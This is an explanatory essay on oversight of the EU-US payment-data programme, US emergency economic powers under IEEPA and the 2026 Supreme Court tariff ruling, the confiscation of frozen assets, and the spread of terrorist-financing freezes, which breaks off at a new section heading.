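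The European Commission still described the rules on retention and deletion as "satisfactorily implemented", which seems generous. The Treasury was working on a software change that would return unused records to the main pool, where the five-year limit would apply again. The two sides agreed to hold the next review at the beginning of 2024, and it should have covered whether the change was finished. The Commission does not appear to have published a seventh report, so the detailed public evidence on searches ends in November 2021.

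### How much a review can detect

The reviewers examined a random sample of 20 searches and found no violations, but a sample that small could easily miss them. If one search in twenty had broken the rules, a random sample of 20 would still contain no violations more than a third of the time. The reviewers also could not see some of the information in their sample because it concerned ongoing investigations. The overseers provide stronger evidence because they checked all 29,807 searches, and the sample is best understood as a check on their work.

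The overseers must rely largely on evidence the Treasury gives them. They can tell whether an analyst has shown a link to terrorism, but not always whether terrorism is the real reason for the search. Suppose an Iranian trading company has paid a militant group and also buys missile parts. An analyst interested only in the missiles could truthfully cite that payment as the justification. The search would comply with the agreement while also serving counter-proliferation. Nothing published shows that this has happened, but the statistics would look the same if it had.

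The review's independence was also limited. Its European members were two Commission officials and two experts from data protection authorities. They signed non-disclosure agreements, relied heavily on the Treasury's written answers, and let the Treasury read the report before publication to identify classified or sensitive material. They said that secrecy had not hampered them and that the report included every problem they had found. They regarded a political judgement on the agreement as outside their mandate, so their finding that the Treasury followed the rules does not address objections to the rules themselves.

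Complaints from the public provide almost no further evidence, because the searches are secret. Europeans may not ask whether the Treasury holds their payment data, but they may ask, through a national data protection authority, whether it has respected their rights. The Treasury received no such requests during the three years.

### The dispute over bulk transfer

The most basic objection is that the Treasury receives an enormous amount of data about people whom nobody suspects. The purpose limit controls searches, which happen after the data has left Europe. The Treasury replies that analysts see only a small proportion of the messages, and only after showing a link to terrorism. It will not say how many messages it receives, because it believes detailed figures would help terrorists identify message types and regions to avoid. Critics therefore cannot tell how large the intrusion is. According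 to the annex, the programme takes 17% of SWIFT's message types, but a single common type might account for a large share of the traffic.

The search controls greatly reduce the risk that an official will read an innocent person's payments, but they cannot rule out a future government changing the rules for data it already holds. The agreement's safeguards are meant to keep applying to that data even after suspension or termination, but Europe would find this hard to enforce once cooperation had broken down.

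An alternative was to search the data in Europe and send only the results to the United States. In 2010 the Council asked the Commission for a plan to do this, and said that if no European system existed after five years, the EU should consider whether to renew the agreement. In November 2013 the Commission concluded that there was no clear case for a European system. After its first five years, the agreement renews automatically each year unless one side gives notice.

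### Europol's check

Europol is supposed to stop requests that are too broad, but its early checks were poor. Its Joint Supervisory Body, a group of national data protection officials, inspected the process in November 2010. It reported the following March that Europol had approved every request, even though the written requests were too abstract and too similar to verify properly. Treasury officials had given some Europol staff further information orally, on condition that nobody took notes, so the supervisors could not check whether that information justified the approvals.

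The requests later improved. At first they named only two al-Qaida leaders. After comments from Europol, the Treasury added other suspects and more evidence about current threats. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which had taken over supervising Europol, inspected the process in February 2019 and still wanted it to be easier to see what had changed from one month's request to the next. After its evaluation for 2019 and 2020, the Treasury also recommended dropping three jurisdictions and two message types that had produced little of value.

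Europol has never found that a request failed to meet the agreement's conditions. That may be because the Treasury prepares its requests carefully, particularly as it adopts most of Europol's suggestions. But Europol also receives many of the leads, so it would lose information it wants if it refused a request. The Commission recognised this danger when it insisted that Europol keep its cooperation on threats separate from its checks. The overseers' record is more convincing because they have refused searches.

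Secrecy has made Europol's role hard for outsiders to judge. When Emily O'Reilly, then the European Ombudsman, asked to see another report by Europol's supervisors, Europol refused because the Treasury had not consented. O'Reilly complained that the United States had in effect received "a veto over the democratic oversight of EU institutions".

### The reports about the NSA

In September 2013 the Brazilian broadcaster Globo and the German magazine *Der Spiegel* reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the National Security Agency (NSA) had gained access to SWIFT data by other means. If so, the NSA had bypassed the agreement, and the overseers could not have noticed because they see only searches in the Treasury's system.

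On 23 October 2013 the European Parliament voted 280 to 254, with 30 abstentions, to call for suspending the agreement. The vote did not bind the Commission or the member states. The Commission had already opened formal consultations with the United States, and in November, relying heavily on American assurances, it announced that it had found no evidence of a breach.

The sixth review examined whether those assurances still held. Its main text says that no US department or agency had collected payment messages from SWIFT in the EU except under the agreement, but the Treasury's written answer in the annex makes that claim only for the Treasury. Both statements refer to collection from SWIFT, and neither explicitly denies that an intelligence agency intercepted messages on their way to a bank or took them from the bank's own computers. The published assurances therefore do not fully answer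 the 2013 reports, though this does not show that the reports were accurate.

### The removals from the privacy board

In 2025 the programme also lost a potential American watchdog, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB), an independent agency that examines counter-terrorism programmes. The board completed a three-year review of the TFTP in November 2020, and its chairman called the programme "thoughtfully designed" and said it appropriately protected privacy. The board's recommendations included detailed written guidance for analysts and a larger role for privacy experts, and the Treasury was still considering them when the European reviewers visited in 2022. The board also described its work in The Hill's *How the US and Europe quietly share data to prevent terrorist attacks*, which notes that much of the SWIFT data comes from American sources, so the review was relevant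 to data outside the scope of the EU agreement.

In January 2025 President Trump removed the three Democratic members of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Just Security explained that this left only Beth Williams, and that without a quorum the board could not start new projects. Two of the removed members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued, and a federal judge ruled for them in May. In *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2025), the D.C. Circuit appeals court put that ruling on hold on 1 July 2025. According to Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues (2025), in *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, the court later postponed the case to await a Supreme Court decision about another agency.

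That decision, on 29 June 2026, favoured the President (Newhouse, 2026, *President can fire independent agency heads without cause, Supreme Court rules*). It probably makes the two members' case harder to win. The appeal still seemed undecided in November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the court to protect the board.

The removals had no obvious direct effect on TFTP searches. The board has no role under the agreement, and neither SWIFT's overseers nor the Commission's depend on the board. PCLOB also continued its existing work. It called fiscal year 2025 its most productive ever, and that year it issued reports on subjects including the terrorist watchlist and facial recognition at airports. Europeans were mainly concerned about a separate agreement on commercial data, for which the EU had relied on the board's findings.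 *European lawmaker says EU is committed to continuing data transfers to US* (Smalley, 2025) reported that the responsible commissioner intended to keep that agreement in force.

The main loss is that the board could not open another review of the TFTP while it lacked a quorum, which matters more because the seventh joint review is also missing. The removals also show the value of overseers whom the President did not appoint and cannot simply dismiss, but that protection is incomplete because the Commission's overseer needs American agreement and a security clearance.

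### Why the overseers could enforce the limit

The evidence that the Treasury's analysts obeyed the limit up to November 2021 is strong by the standards of secret programmes. They had a reason to use the data for other purposes, and outside overseers checked every search and stopped some because the link to terrorism was too weak. For the years since then, the public has little more than the Treasury's assurances. The evidence about searches also does not cover what police forces did with the leads, or what the NSA may have done elsewhere.

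The limit held in large part because the overseers can stop a search. They can keep the results from the analyst or prevent their use, whereas an auditor who finds a violation a year later can only report it. The agreement also requires analysts to write down their evidence about the subject of each search, so the overseers can judge that evidence instead of guessing what the analyst intends. And since the data stays in one system, there are no copies elsewhere for analysts to search unobserved.

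The agreement was not the only reason the safeguards worked, because Bruguière had found them effective before it existed. The Treasury already had good reason to be careful after the programme's exposure in 2006, when a scandal could have ended SWIFT's cooperation. The agreement made it harder for the Treasury to abandon the safeguards later. The EU may suspend the agreement immediately if the United States breaches it, and either side may end it for any reason with six months' notice. A threat to cut off the data is more powerful than an auditor's complaint, but the EU has become less likely to carry it out as its own police have come to depend on the leads.

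## The US emergency freezing power and its ban on use for any other purpose

SWIFT's overseers check searches of payment data during the search or soon afterwards, but nobody outside the executive checks freezes under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) that promptly. The act relies instead on its ban on using the power for any purpose other than dealing with the declared emergency. Congress wrote the ban in 1977, after decades in which Presidents had declared an emergency for one reason and then used it for another.

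### How a wartime law became a peacetime power

Section 5(b) of the older law, the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, let the President regulate foreign exchange and transfers of credit abroad during the First World War. *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (Casey, Rennack and Elsea, 2024) traces how Presidents and Congress extended it. In March 1933 President Roosevelt used section 5(b) to suspend all transactions at every American bank for four days, although the country was at peace and most of the transactions were domestic. The outgoing attorney general had thought there was only a "shoe string" of legal authority for such an order. Three days later, after a 38-minute debate in which the House had no copies of the bill, Congress ratified Roosevelt's order and extended section 5(b) to any national emergency the President declared. In 1941 Congress added a power to vest foreign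 property, meaning to take permanent title to it.

Presidents then left their emergencies in force, and their successors reused them.

| Emergency | Original reason | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt, 1933 | The banking crisis | Controls on hoarding and exporting gold under Eisenhower and Kennedy |
| Truman, 1950 | The Korean War | Sanctions on Vietnam, Cuba and Cambodia; Johnson's 1968 limits on American companies' investment abroad |
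| Nixon, 1971 | The balance of payments | Ford's export controls, when the statute behind them lapsed in 1976 |

Johnson relied on Truman's declaration to impose limits that had nothing to do with Korea. He wanted to protect the balance of payments after Britain devalued the pound. In the mid-1970s a special Senate committee reported that the country had been in a state of emergency since 9 March 1933, and that at least 470 emergency statutes had no time limit. A House committee complained that section 5(b) required no reports, set no time limit and gave Congress no way to end an emergency. It also found that measures taken under the act were "rarely related to the circumstances" of the declared emergency.

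Congress responded with two laws. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 requires the President to notify Congress of each emergency and to renew it every year. The 1977 legislation confined the Trading with the Enemy Act to wartime and created IEEPA for peacetime, without the power to vest property. The House report said that emergencies were "rare and brief", and that Presidents should use the new powers only in a real emergency "and for no other purpose". Existing sanctions under the old act, including those on Cuba, could continue. Casey and colleagues quote one account that Congress was more interested in improving future use of the powers than in "remedying past abuses".

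### What the purpose clause controls

Under section 1701 of the U.S. Code chapter, the President can use the freezing powers only after declaring an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat to the country's security, foreign relations or economy. The threat must come wholly or substantially from abroad. Section 1701(b) says that the powers "may not be exercised for any other purpose" and that any use against a new threat "shall be based on a new declaration of national emergency".

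Under this clause, Johnson could not have relied in 1968 on Truman's emergency. He would have had to declare a new one over the balance of payments and send Congress a report explaining why the threat was unusual, why the measures were necessary and which countries they affected. But he could probably have done this in a week. The clause ties each measure to a declared emergency but leaves the President to decide which emergencies to declare.

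The act does not define "unusual", "extraordinary" or "emergency", and courts have generally deferred to the President's finding that an emergency exists. In 1976 Congress kept the power to end an emergency by a concurrent resolution of both houses, which a President cannot veto. But the Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress could not use such resolutions to cancel executive actions, and Congress switched to a joint resolution, which the President can veto. Ending an emergency against the President's wishes therefore usually takes two-thirds of each house. IEEPA still contains a provision on what happens when Congress ends an emergency by concurrent resolution, although Congress can no longer end one that way.

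Annual renewal has not been much of a check either, and some experts call it a formality. According to Casey and colleagues, Congress did not try to end an IEEPA emergency until 2023. Congress has more often told Presidents to use the act against particular targets.

### From Iran to the International Criminal Court

After Iranians took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage, President Carter declared the first IEEPA emergency on 14 November 1979 and froze the Iranian government's assets. The hostages came home in January 1981, but the emergency is still in force. On 3 November 2026, the White House's *Continuation of the National Emergency With Respect to Iran* (2026) extended it into its 48th year, on the grounds that relations with Iran were not yet normal and that the two countries were still carrying out their 1981 agreements.

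It is hard to call this a breach of section 1701(b), because Carter's order defined the threat as "the situation in Iran" rather than the hostage-taking, and that description has applied ever since. The breadth of the purpose limit therefore depends on how the President describes the threat. A narrower description would have made each later renewal harder to justify.

Early declarations concerned foreign states, so it was clear whose property each order covered. Later ones targeted kinds of conduct. In 1995 President Clinton declared emergencies over groups that threatened the Middle East peace process and over Colombian drug traffickers. President George W. Bush declared one over terrorism after the September 11 attacks, and President Obama declared one over malicious cyber operations in 2015. These orders set out criteria, and officials then add names for as long as the emergency lasts.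 Each new name needs a designation but no new declaration, and so no new report to Congress explaining why this person is part of an extraordinary threat.

The sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC) are the strongest evidence against the view that the clause restricts which emergencies a president can declare. The court tries people for war crimes and other grave offences, and the United States is not a member. In June 2020 President Trump declared an emergency over its investigation of alleged crimes in Afghanistan, including some by Americans, and his administration froze any property the court's chief prosecutor had in the United States. President Biden ended that emergency in 2021. Trump declared another in February 2025, after the court issued an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister, and his administration later sanctioned the new chief prosecutor, his deputies and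 several judges. In July 2025 it used the February order against Francesca Albanese, a United Nations investigator who did not work for the court.

Trump followed the procedure in section 1701(b), making a new declaration each time. Supporters of the sanctions argue that the United States never accepted the International Criminal Court's jurisdiction and that its warrants could expose American soldiers and officials to arrest, which is plainly a matter of foreign policy. Critics answer that a court investigation announced years in advance is nothing like an embassy siege, and that the sanctions are meant to change how judges rule. The freeze may catch no money, since a judge in The Hague may own nothing in the United States. The sanctions' main effects come from the ban on dealing with the person, which leads banks, card companies and online services to drop them.

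Judges in New York in 2021 and in Maine in 2025 gave some relief to Americans who worked with the prosecutor's office and feared penalties for it. Both relied on the constitutional protection of free speech, and neither held that there was no emergency. Another challenge to the sanctions was still awaiting a ruling in November 2026. Balouziyeh (2026), in *[R]evolution or Devolution for International Criminal Justice?*, wrote that the ruling would decide whether the legal order built in 1945 "faces renewal or decay".

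By September 2025, Presidents had declared 77 emergencies under IEEPA, and 46 were still in force, according to an update by Casey and colleagues. The figures had been 69 and 39 in January 2024, so eight new emergencies had begun in 20 months and only one had ended. The total has probably grown since. Powell (2026), in *Donald Trump Issues Order on 24 Nations, Trump Declares A National Emergency*, reported another emergency in August 2026, over electrical grid equipment tied to 24 embargoed countries. Congress expected IEEPA emergencies to be rare and brief, but Presidents have declared more than one and a half a year on average, and they often last nearly a decade.

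### The exceptions for information and aid

Section 1702(b) takes some subjects out of the President's reach whatever the emergency. IEEPA gives no authority to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly":

- personal communications that do not transfer anything of value
- donations of articles such as food, clothing and medicine to relieve human suffering
- the import or export of information and informational materials, such as books, films and news feeds
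- transactions that ordinarily go with travel, such as paying for a hotel

The exceptions for communications and donations date from 1977. Congress added the exception for information in 1988. In 1994 it widened that exception and added the one for travel.

Courts have enforced the information exception. In August 2020 Trump used IEEPA to ban transactions with TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, over fears that China would collect Americans' data. The government argued that it was regulating business dealings, not videos. Federal judges in Washington and Philadelphia blocked the restrictions by the end of the year, finding that they probably amounted to an indirect ban on informational materials. Neither judge had to decide whether TikTok was an extraordinary threat, because the exception applied even if it was.

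In 2024 Congress passed a separate law that required TikTok's owner to sell the app or see it banned. The law did not contain IEEPA's exception, so TikTok's users lost that protection, but only after a public debate and a vote in both houses. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025.

Officials have also tried to narrow the exception by interpretation. In 2003 the Treasury said that an American publisher of engineering journals needed a licence to edit papers by Iranian authors, reasoning that editing was a service and not the import of a finished work. Publishers sued, and in December 2004 the Treasury issued a general licence for most ordinary publishing. The licence solved the publishers' immediate problem, but it did not settle what the statute meant and is easier to withdraw than a statutory exception.

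The donations exception has held up much worse, because the President can override it by determining that the donations would seriously impair the ability to deal with the emergency, are a response to coercion, or would endanger American forces in or near hostilities. Bush made such a determination in the terrorism order of September 2001, and later orders have repeated it as a standard clause. A charity that wants to send medicine to a hospital run by a designated group therefore usually needs permission from the Treasury. In December 2022 the Treasury issued general licences that allow much humanitarian work across its sanctions programmes, and aid groups now rely on them for much of what Congress tried to guarantee in 1977.

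The two exceptions are in the same subsection, but Congress let the President override only the one covering food and medicine. Presidents have used that override almost automatically, without having to show that a particular shipment would do harm.

### The tariff ruling

For most of IEEPA's history, courts rarely had to decide how far its list of powers extended. That changed in 2025, when Trump became the first President to use the law to impose tariffs. He declared emergencies over illegal drugs and over "large and persistent" trade deficits, and imposed tariffs to deal with both. One set put a 25% duty on most goods from Canada and Mexico and an initial 10% duty on most Chinese goods. The other started at 10% on imports from all trading partners.

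Small businesses and 12 states sued in two cases and won both, but the lower courts paused their rulings (Congressional Research Service, 2026), so importers kept paying the tariffs. On 20 February 2026, in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held by six votes to three that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs.

The government relied on two words, "regulate" and "importation", which are 16 words apart in section 1702. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for the majority, reasoned that a power to regulate does not ordinarily include a power to tax. The government could not name another statute in which it did. Reading a power to tax into IEEPA would also make part of the act unconstitutional, because the same phrase covers exports, which the Constitution forbids Congress to tax. When Congress delegates power over tariffs, it uses words such as "duty" and sets limits,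 such as a cap of 15% for 150 days.

Justice Kagan made the same point by counting the provision's nine verbs, such as "block" and "prohibit", and 11 objects, such as "transfer" and "importation". They combine into 99 permitted actions, and on the government's reading only one of them would raise revenue.

The six justices disagreed on method. Roberts, Gorsuch and Barrett also applied the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear authority from Congress for a power of great economic and political importance. Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson thought ordinary interpretation was enough. Jackson added evidence from the committee reports of 1941 and 1977, which describe a power to freeze and control foreign property.

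Justice Kavanaugh, dissenting with Thomas and Alito, argued that tariffs are a traditional way to regulate imports and that a court had upheld Nixon's 1971 tariffs under the same words in the older act. He found it odd that a President could block every import from China but could not charge a one-dollar duty. The majority replied that a tariff differs in kind from a ban because it takes money from Americans for the Treasury.

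The outcome depended entirely on which actions the act permits, and the purpose clause played no part in it. The challengers had also argued that the tariffs did not deal with an unusual and extraordinary threat, but the majority did not address that argument, and Kavanaugh dismissed it as insubstantial.

In May 2025 the Court of International Trade ruled that the drug tariffs did not "deal with" trafficking, because a tax on lawful goods does nothing directly to stop smugglers and only puts pressure on their governments. The reasoning is appealing, but requiring a direct link between the measure and the threat would cast doubt on most American sanctions, since freezing a foreign minister's bank account also works by pressure. The appeals court and the Supreme Court both reached the same result without requiring a direct link.

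### Limiting ends and limiting means

IEEPA limits both the ends for which the President may use its powers and the means he may use, and courts have treated these limits very differently. To enforce the limit on ends, a judge must decide whether a threat is real, or whether the President's stated reason is the true one, often without seeing the intelligence. Enforcing the limit on means involves comparing what the President did with the list of verbs in the statute. Roberts disclaimed any "special competence in matters of economics or foreign affairs", but neither the Court nor the judges in the TikTok cases needed it to make that comparison.

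A limit on means cannot stop a President from using a listed power for a bad reason, and freezing is central to IEEPA's list. The ruling would not help an ICC judge whose account an American bank has blocked. If anything, Jackson's account of the history confirms that Congress wanted the act to allow such freezes. A President may also find another statute that allows the forbidden tool. Kavanaugh predicted that other laws could support most of the same tariffs, and said the President had "checked the wrong statutory box". That understates the difference, because several of those laws require investigations or cap the rate and duration of tariffs, but he was right that the dispute could continue under other laws.

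Roberts did show some concern about the purposes for which a President might use emergency powers. He quoted Justice Robert Jackson's 1952 warning that such powers "tend to kindle emergencies", and noted that the government considered an emergency declaration unreviewable. In that case, he thought, only a veto-proof majority in Congress could restrain the President. Kavanaugh thought this too bleak, since either house can refuse to fund a policy or hold up other business that the President cares about. But both were describing political restraints, and neither suggested that a court would review the President's choice of emergency.

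That leaves reform to Congress. The law professor Ilya Somin, who helped bring one of the tariff cases, argues in *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (2026) that Congress has an opportunity to begin enacting constraints. But its latest major sanctions law, a package Trump signed in September 2026, gave the White House broad new authority, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Guide to Trump's Second-Term Sanctions*.

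### When frozen money becomes compensation

The most valuable limit on means in the 1977 act may have been that Congress left out the power to vest foreign property, so a President could hold an owner's money but could not take it. This also makes a freeze useful in a negotiation, because the President can offer to give the money back. In January 1981 the United States agreed to release most of Iran's frozen assets, Iran freed the hostages, and American companies had to take their claims against Iran to an international tribunal. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) the Supreme Court upheld the main parts of the agreement and described frozen assets as a "bargaining chip".

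IEEPA has always let the President keep property frozen after an emergency ends if this is necessary because of claims involving the country or its nationals. A freeze could therefore preserve money that creditors might one day receive. Since 2001, Congress has gone much further and allowed the government or private claimants to take that money.

The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 made the first change, adding to IEEPA a power to confiscate property in wartime or after an attack. The power applies only to the property of foreigners who planned, aided or took part in the war or attack. Bush used it in March 2003, at the start of the Iraq war, to take about $1.7 billion that the United States had frozen after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. The government spent the money in Iraq, partly on the salaries of public employees. In July 2003, 17 Americans whom Iraq had tortured as prisoners in the 1991 Gulf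 War won a judgment against it, but a federal court refused to let them collect from the confiscated money. The government's new use for the money ruled out using it to compensate the former prisoners, which many people would have thought fairer.

By then Congress had opened frozen assets to victims through section 201 of the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. Under that section, people who have won a judgment for an act of terrorism may collect their compensatory damages from the blocked assets of the terrorist party responsible, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". A terrorist party can be an individual, an organisation or a state that the US government lists as a sponsor of terrorism, and the section also covers the blocked assets of bodies that the party controls. In 2012 Congress passed a law that made about $1.75 billion in bond assets linked to Iran's central bank available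 to particular groups of victims. The Supreme Court upheld that law in *Bank Markazi v. Peterson* (2016).

A state might have $1 billion frozen in New York while victims of a bombing it sponsored hold judgments for $600 million. If the victims collect from the frozen money, the state that harmed them pays, which it might otherwise never do. But a President who later wants the state to give up a weapons programme can then offer to release only $400 million. If more lawsuits are pending, the state may reasonably assume that it will lose the rest too, so the freeze gives it no reason to negotiate. President Clinton had resisted earlier attempts to open frozen assets to victims partly for this reason.

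The case for paying victims grows stronger as a freeze gets older. After 40 years, the owner's title to money it cannot touch is close to a formality, and the prospect of getting the money back has evidently not changed the owner's behaviour. Leaving the money in a bank then protects a bargaining position that nobody is using, while victims with court judgments go unpaid.

### The Afghan reserves

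The Afghan central bank had about $7 billion at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York when the Taliban took Kabul in August 2021. Families of people killed on September 11 held judgments against the Taliban, which had sheltered al-Qaida, and they tried to collect from the reserves under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. On 11 February 2022, President Biden declared an emergency over Afghanistan's humanitarian crisis and risk of economic collapse, and blocked the money. The administration said it would seek to use $3.5 billion for the benefit of the Afghan people and leave the rest in the United States while the courts considered the families' claims. In September 2022, the money intended for the Afghan people went to a new fund in Switzerland, outside the Taliban's control.

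The second half of this plan is hard to reconcile with the declared purpose. Biden had named the suffering of Afghans as the threat, yet half of their country's frozen reserves stayed available to American plaintiffs. The administration did not award the money to the families, and could say it was only respecting the courts. But by splitting the reserves this way, it treated compensation as a possible use of a freeze whose stated aim was relief.

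Although the families had a stronger claim to sympathy, their legal argument was weaker. Afghanistan was not on the list of state sponsors of terrorism, so they had to show that the central bank was an arm of the Taliban. In February 2023 Judge George Daniels of the federal court in Manhattan ruled against them, holding that the bank had immunity as part of a foreign state. He also held that treating it as an arm of the Taliban would require him to recognise the Taliban as Afghanistan's government, which only the President may do. The federal appeals court in New York affirmed the result in 2025.

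Opponents of the families' claim also pointed out that the reserves supported Afghanistan's currency and included deposits from Afghan commercial banks, and so indirectly the savings of people who had themselves suffered under the Taliban. Victims who sought Iranian assets could at least say that the government that owned the assets had sponsored the attack.

### The 2024 act on Russian state assets

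After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. Most of the reserves were in Europe, and only around $5 billion were in the United States. IEEPA's confiscation power did not apply, because the United States was not fighting Russia and Russia had not attacked it. Congress therefore passed the REPO for Ukrainians Act, which Biden signed on 24 April 2024.

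The act lets the President confiscate Russian state assets and put the proceeds in a fund for Ukraine's reconstruction and other aid. The President must first certify to Congress, among other things, that confiscation is in the national interest and that the United States has coordinated with its main allies. The power lapses within five years. The act restricts the release of the assets until Russia has ended its aggression and either Ukraine has received compensation or Russia is taking part in a genuine process to provide it. Biden left office without using the confiscation power.

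Supporters of confiscation argue that Russia owes Ukraine far more than the frozen sum, that it is unlikely to pay willingly, and that otherwise taxpayers in other countries will pay for the damage. The main legal objection is that confiscation, unlike a freeze, is not reversible. International law allows a state to take countermeasures that would normally be unlawful to stop another state's wrongdoing, but these should be reversible as far as possible. Opponents also fear that other governments will move their reserves out of dollars, or confiscate American property in some later dispute. Supporters reply that the freeze has already shown every central bank the risk of holding dollars. That is true, but the risk of losing reserves altogether is more serious than the risk of losing access to them.

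The bargaining argument also persists. In November 2025, a draft peace plan from the Trump administration proposed investing $100 billion of frozen Russian assets in American-led reconstruction in Ukraine, with half of the profits going to the United States. Under the plan, a freeze that governments had imposed to stop an invasion would also have earned one of them investment income.

Congress made all of these changes by openly amending the law, but it applied them to money that was already frozen. The government can freeze property quickly and on thin evidence. One justification is that the owner keeps title and may get the property back. If a later law gives that property to someone else, the owner loses it permanently, even though the original freeze came with only the lighter protections of a temporary measure. Victims who use the 2002 act do need a court judgment, which is a real safeguard,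 but many win by default because a hostile state or armed group does not appear in court.

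## How terrorist-financing freezes spread to new targets

The United States freezes terrorist money mainly under the emergency that President Bush declared after the September 11 attacks. It also uses that emergency to carry out duties that the United Nations Security Council has placed on every state. The Council's freezes began in 1999 with a narrow set of targets. In 2001 the Council ordered all states to freeze terrorist funds but left each state to decide who was a terrorist.

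### From a UN list to an open-ended duty

In Resolution 1267 of October 1999, the UN Security Council demanded that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, hand over Osama bin Laden, whom they were sheltering. American prosecutors had charged him over the 1998 bombings of two US embassies in Africa. To press the Taliban to comply, the Council told states to freeze any funds that a committee of its members identified as the Taliban's. In December 2000 it extended the freeze to bin Laden and his associates, including al-Qaida. It dropped the freeze's link to Afghanistan in 2002 and added Islamic State in 2015.

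A measure to put pressure on one government had thus become a campaign against a worldwide network. But the Council made each change in a published resolution, and no state could add a name to the list without the committee's agreement. The people on the list had less protection, with no independent office to complain to until 2009. In 2010, Britain's Supreme Court struck down orders the government had used to apply the UN freezes.

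The UN's *Security Council Resolution 1373*, adopted on 28 September 2001, requires every state to "freeze without delay" the funds of people who commit terrorist acts, attempt them or help with them, but it does not list those people by name. Some of its duties come from a 1999 treaty on terrorist financing, which few states had ratified by then. The treaty defined the violence it covered, but the Council left that definition out of the resolution.

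Just Security's *An Undefined Defining Moment* (2021) explains that the Security Council wanted to act quickly, while negotiators in the General Assembly had been arguing about a definition of terrorism since the mid-1990s. They disagreed mainly over people fighting a foreign occupation. Jeremy Greenstock, the British ambassador who first chaired the committee monitoring the resolution, said that "what looks, smells and kills like terrorism is terrorism". Leaving terrorism undefined was defensible in autumn 2001, since the Council might have passed nothing if it had insisted on a definition.

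States adopted more than 140 counter-terrorism laws, and governments including those of Egypt, Turkey and China used broad definitions of terrorism against political opponents, human rights defenders and journalists. Diplomats had instead expected some governments to define terrorism too narrowly and so protect armed groups they favoured. According to Just Security, neither the Council nor its committee has ever publicly questioned a state's decision about who is a terrorist.

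The Security Council offered a definition of terrorism in Resolution 1566 of 2004 but did not make it binding. The Global Observatory calls the definition narrow because an act must meet all three of its conditions. The person must intend to kill or seriously injure people or to take hostages, must commit an offence under an existing counter-terrorism treaty, and must aim to terrorise people or put pressure on a government. Damage to property alone would not qualify. Many national definitions, including the American one, are broader.

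### The American order and its one change of test

President Bush signed Executive Order 13224 five days before the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1373. The order's list of targets has since changed far more than its legal test for who can be listed.

| Step | Legal test for a freeze | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 order | New | Al-Qaida, then other armed groups and some American charities |
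| 2019 amendment | Wider in most respects | Leaders, trainees and supporters of more kinds of act |
| February 2025 designations | Unchanged | Eight drug cartels and gangs |
| September 2025 memorandum | Unchanged, with no new freezing power | Domestic groups and their funders, through investigations |
| November 2025 designations | Unchanged | Four European far-left groups |
| August 2026 designations | Unchanged | An Italian internet collective and two pro-Palestinian groups |

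*Executive Order 13224* (Federal Register, 2001) defines terrorism as a violent act, or one dangerous to life, property or infrastructure, that appears intended to intimidate civilians, to influence a government by intimidation, or to affect a government's conduct through mass destruction, assassination, kidnapping or hostage-taking. The definition does not mention al-Qaida or any ideology. Within weeks the State Department used the order against Hamas, Colombia's FARC guerrillas and 17 November, a small Greek Marxist group that had killed American officials.

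The order allowed the State Department to designate foreigners whose terrorism threatened American nationals or the country's security, foreign policy or economy. The Treasury could then designate anyone, foreign or American, who supported such acts, acted for a listed person, or was merely "otherwise associated with" one. The order required no advance warning, because a target could move money instantly.

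President Trump rewrote these grounds in September 2019. He did not need a vote in Congress, because Congress had not written them. The amended order added people who had trained for terrorism and the leaders of designated groups. It also let the Treasury cut a foreign bank off from the American banking system for knowingly handling a significant transaction for a designated person. The White House argued that the departments could now act faster against leaders and cut off money to terrorists' supporters.

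Another change, to the ground for punishing support, matters more to the later cases. In 2001 that ground referred to "such acts of terrorism", which most naturally meant acts that threatened Americans or American interests. The 2019 text covers support for any act that meets the order's definition of terrorism. Suppose a Danish group pays for an arson attack on a Danish courthouse to frighten the government into changing a law. Under the 2001 wording, the Treasury would have had to explain how the fire threatened the United States, unless the group had ties to someone already on the list. It can now rely on the fire and its apparent aim.

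The old requirement may not have excluded much, since officials can describe many foreign crimes as threats to American foreign policy. IEEPA's purpose clause still ties every freeze to the declared emergency. The amendment also narrowed the test in one way by dropping the "otherwise associated with" ground, under which officials could freeze the money of someone who had not helped anyone.

### American charities in court

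American charities tested the 2001 order most directly, in lawsuits summarised in WilmerHale's *Limits of IEEPA's Designation Authority*. The Holy Land Foundation, a relief charity in Texas, lost because the court found ample evidence of its financial ties to Hamas. Al Haramain, a charity in Oregon, persuaded a federal appeals court that the Treasury had denied it due process by failing to give its reasons. The designation still stood because the court found that the mistake had not affected the outcome.

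The Treasury froze the assets of KindHearts, an Ohio charity, on a provisional finding that it supported Hamas. A federal judge held that the freeze was a seizure under the Fourth Amendment, which protects against unreasonable searches and seizures. The judges in the Al Haramain case also accepted that the amendment applied, observing that a blocking order "effectively shuts down the private entity". Other courts have held that a freeze is not a seizure.

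A charity can therefore win an argument about procedure and still go out of business. Its donors leave, its staff go unpaid, and it may need the Treasury's permission to pay a lawyer. Boyle (2021), in *Checking the President's Sanctions Powers*, adds that the Treasury need not hold a hearing and has no deadline for deciding a challenge. A court reviewing the designation looks at the file the government assembled, which may include hearsay, and defers heavily to the government's conclusion.

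In these cases, the government accused people of links to armed groups, which the order was meant to target. The charities mainly disputed whether the evidence was good enough and whether they had a fair chance to answer it. The 2025 and 2026 designations instead raised a dispute about what counts as terrorism.

### Drug cartels as terrorists

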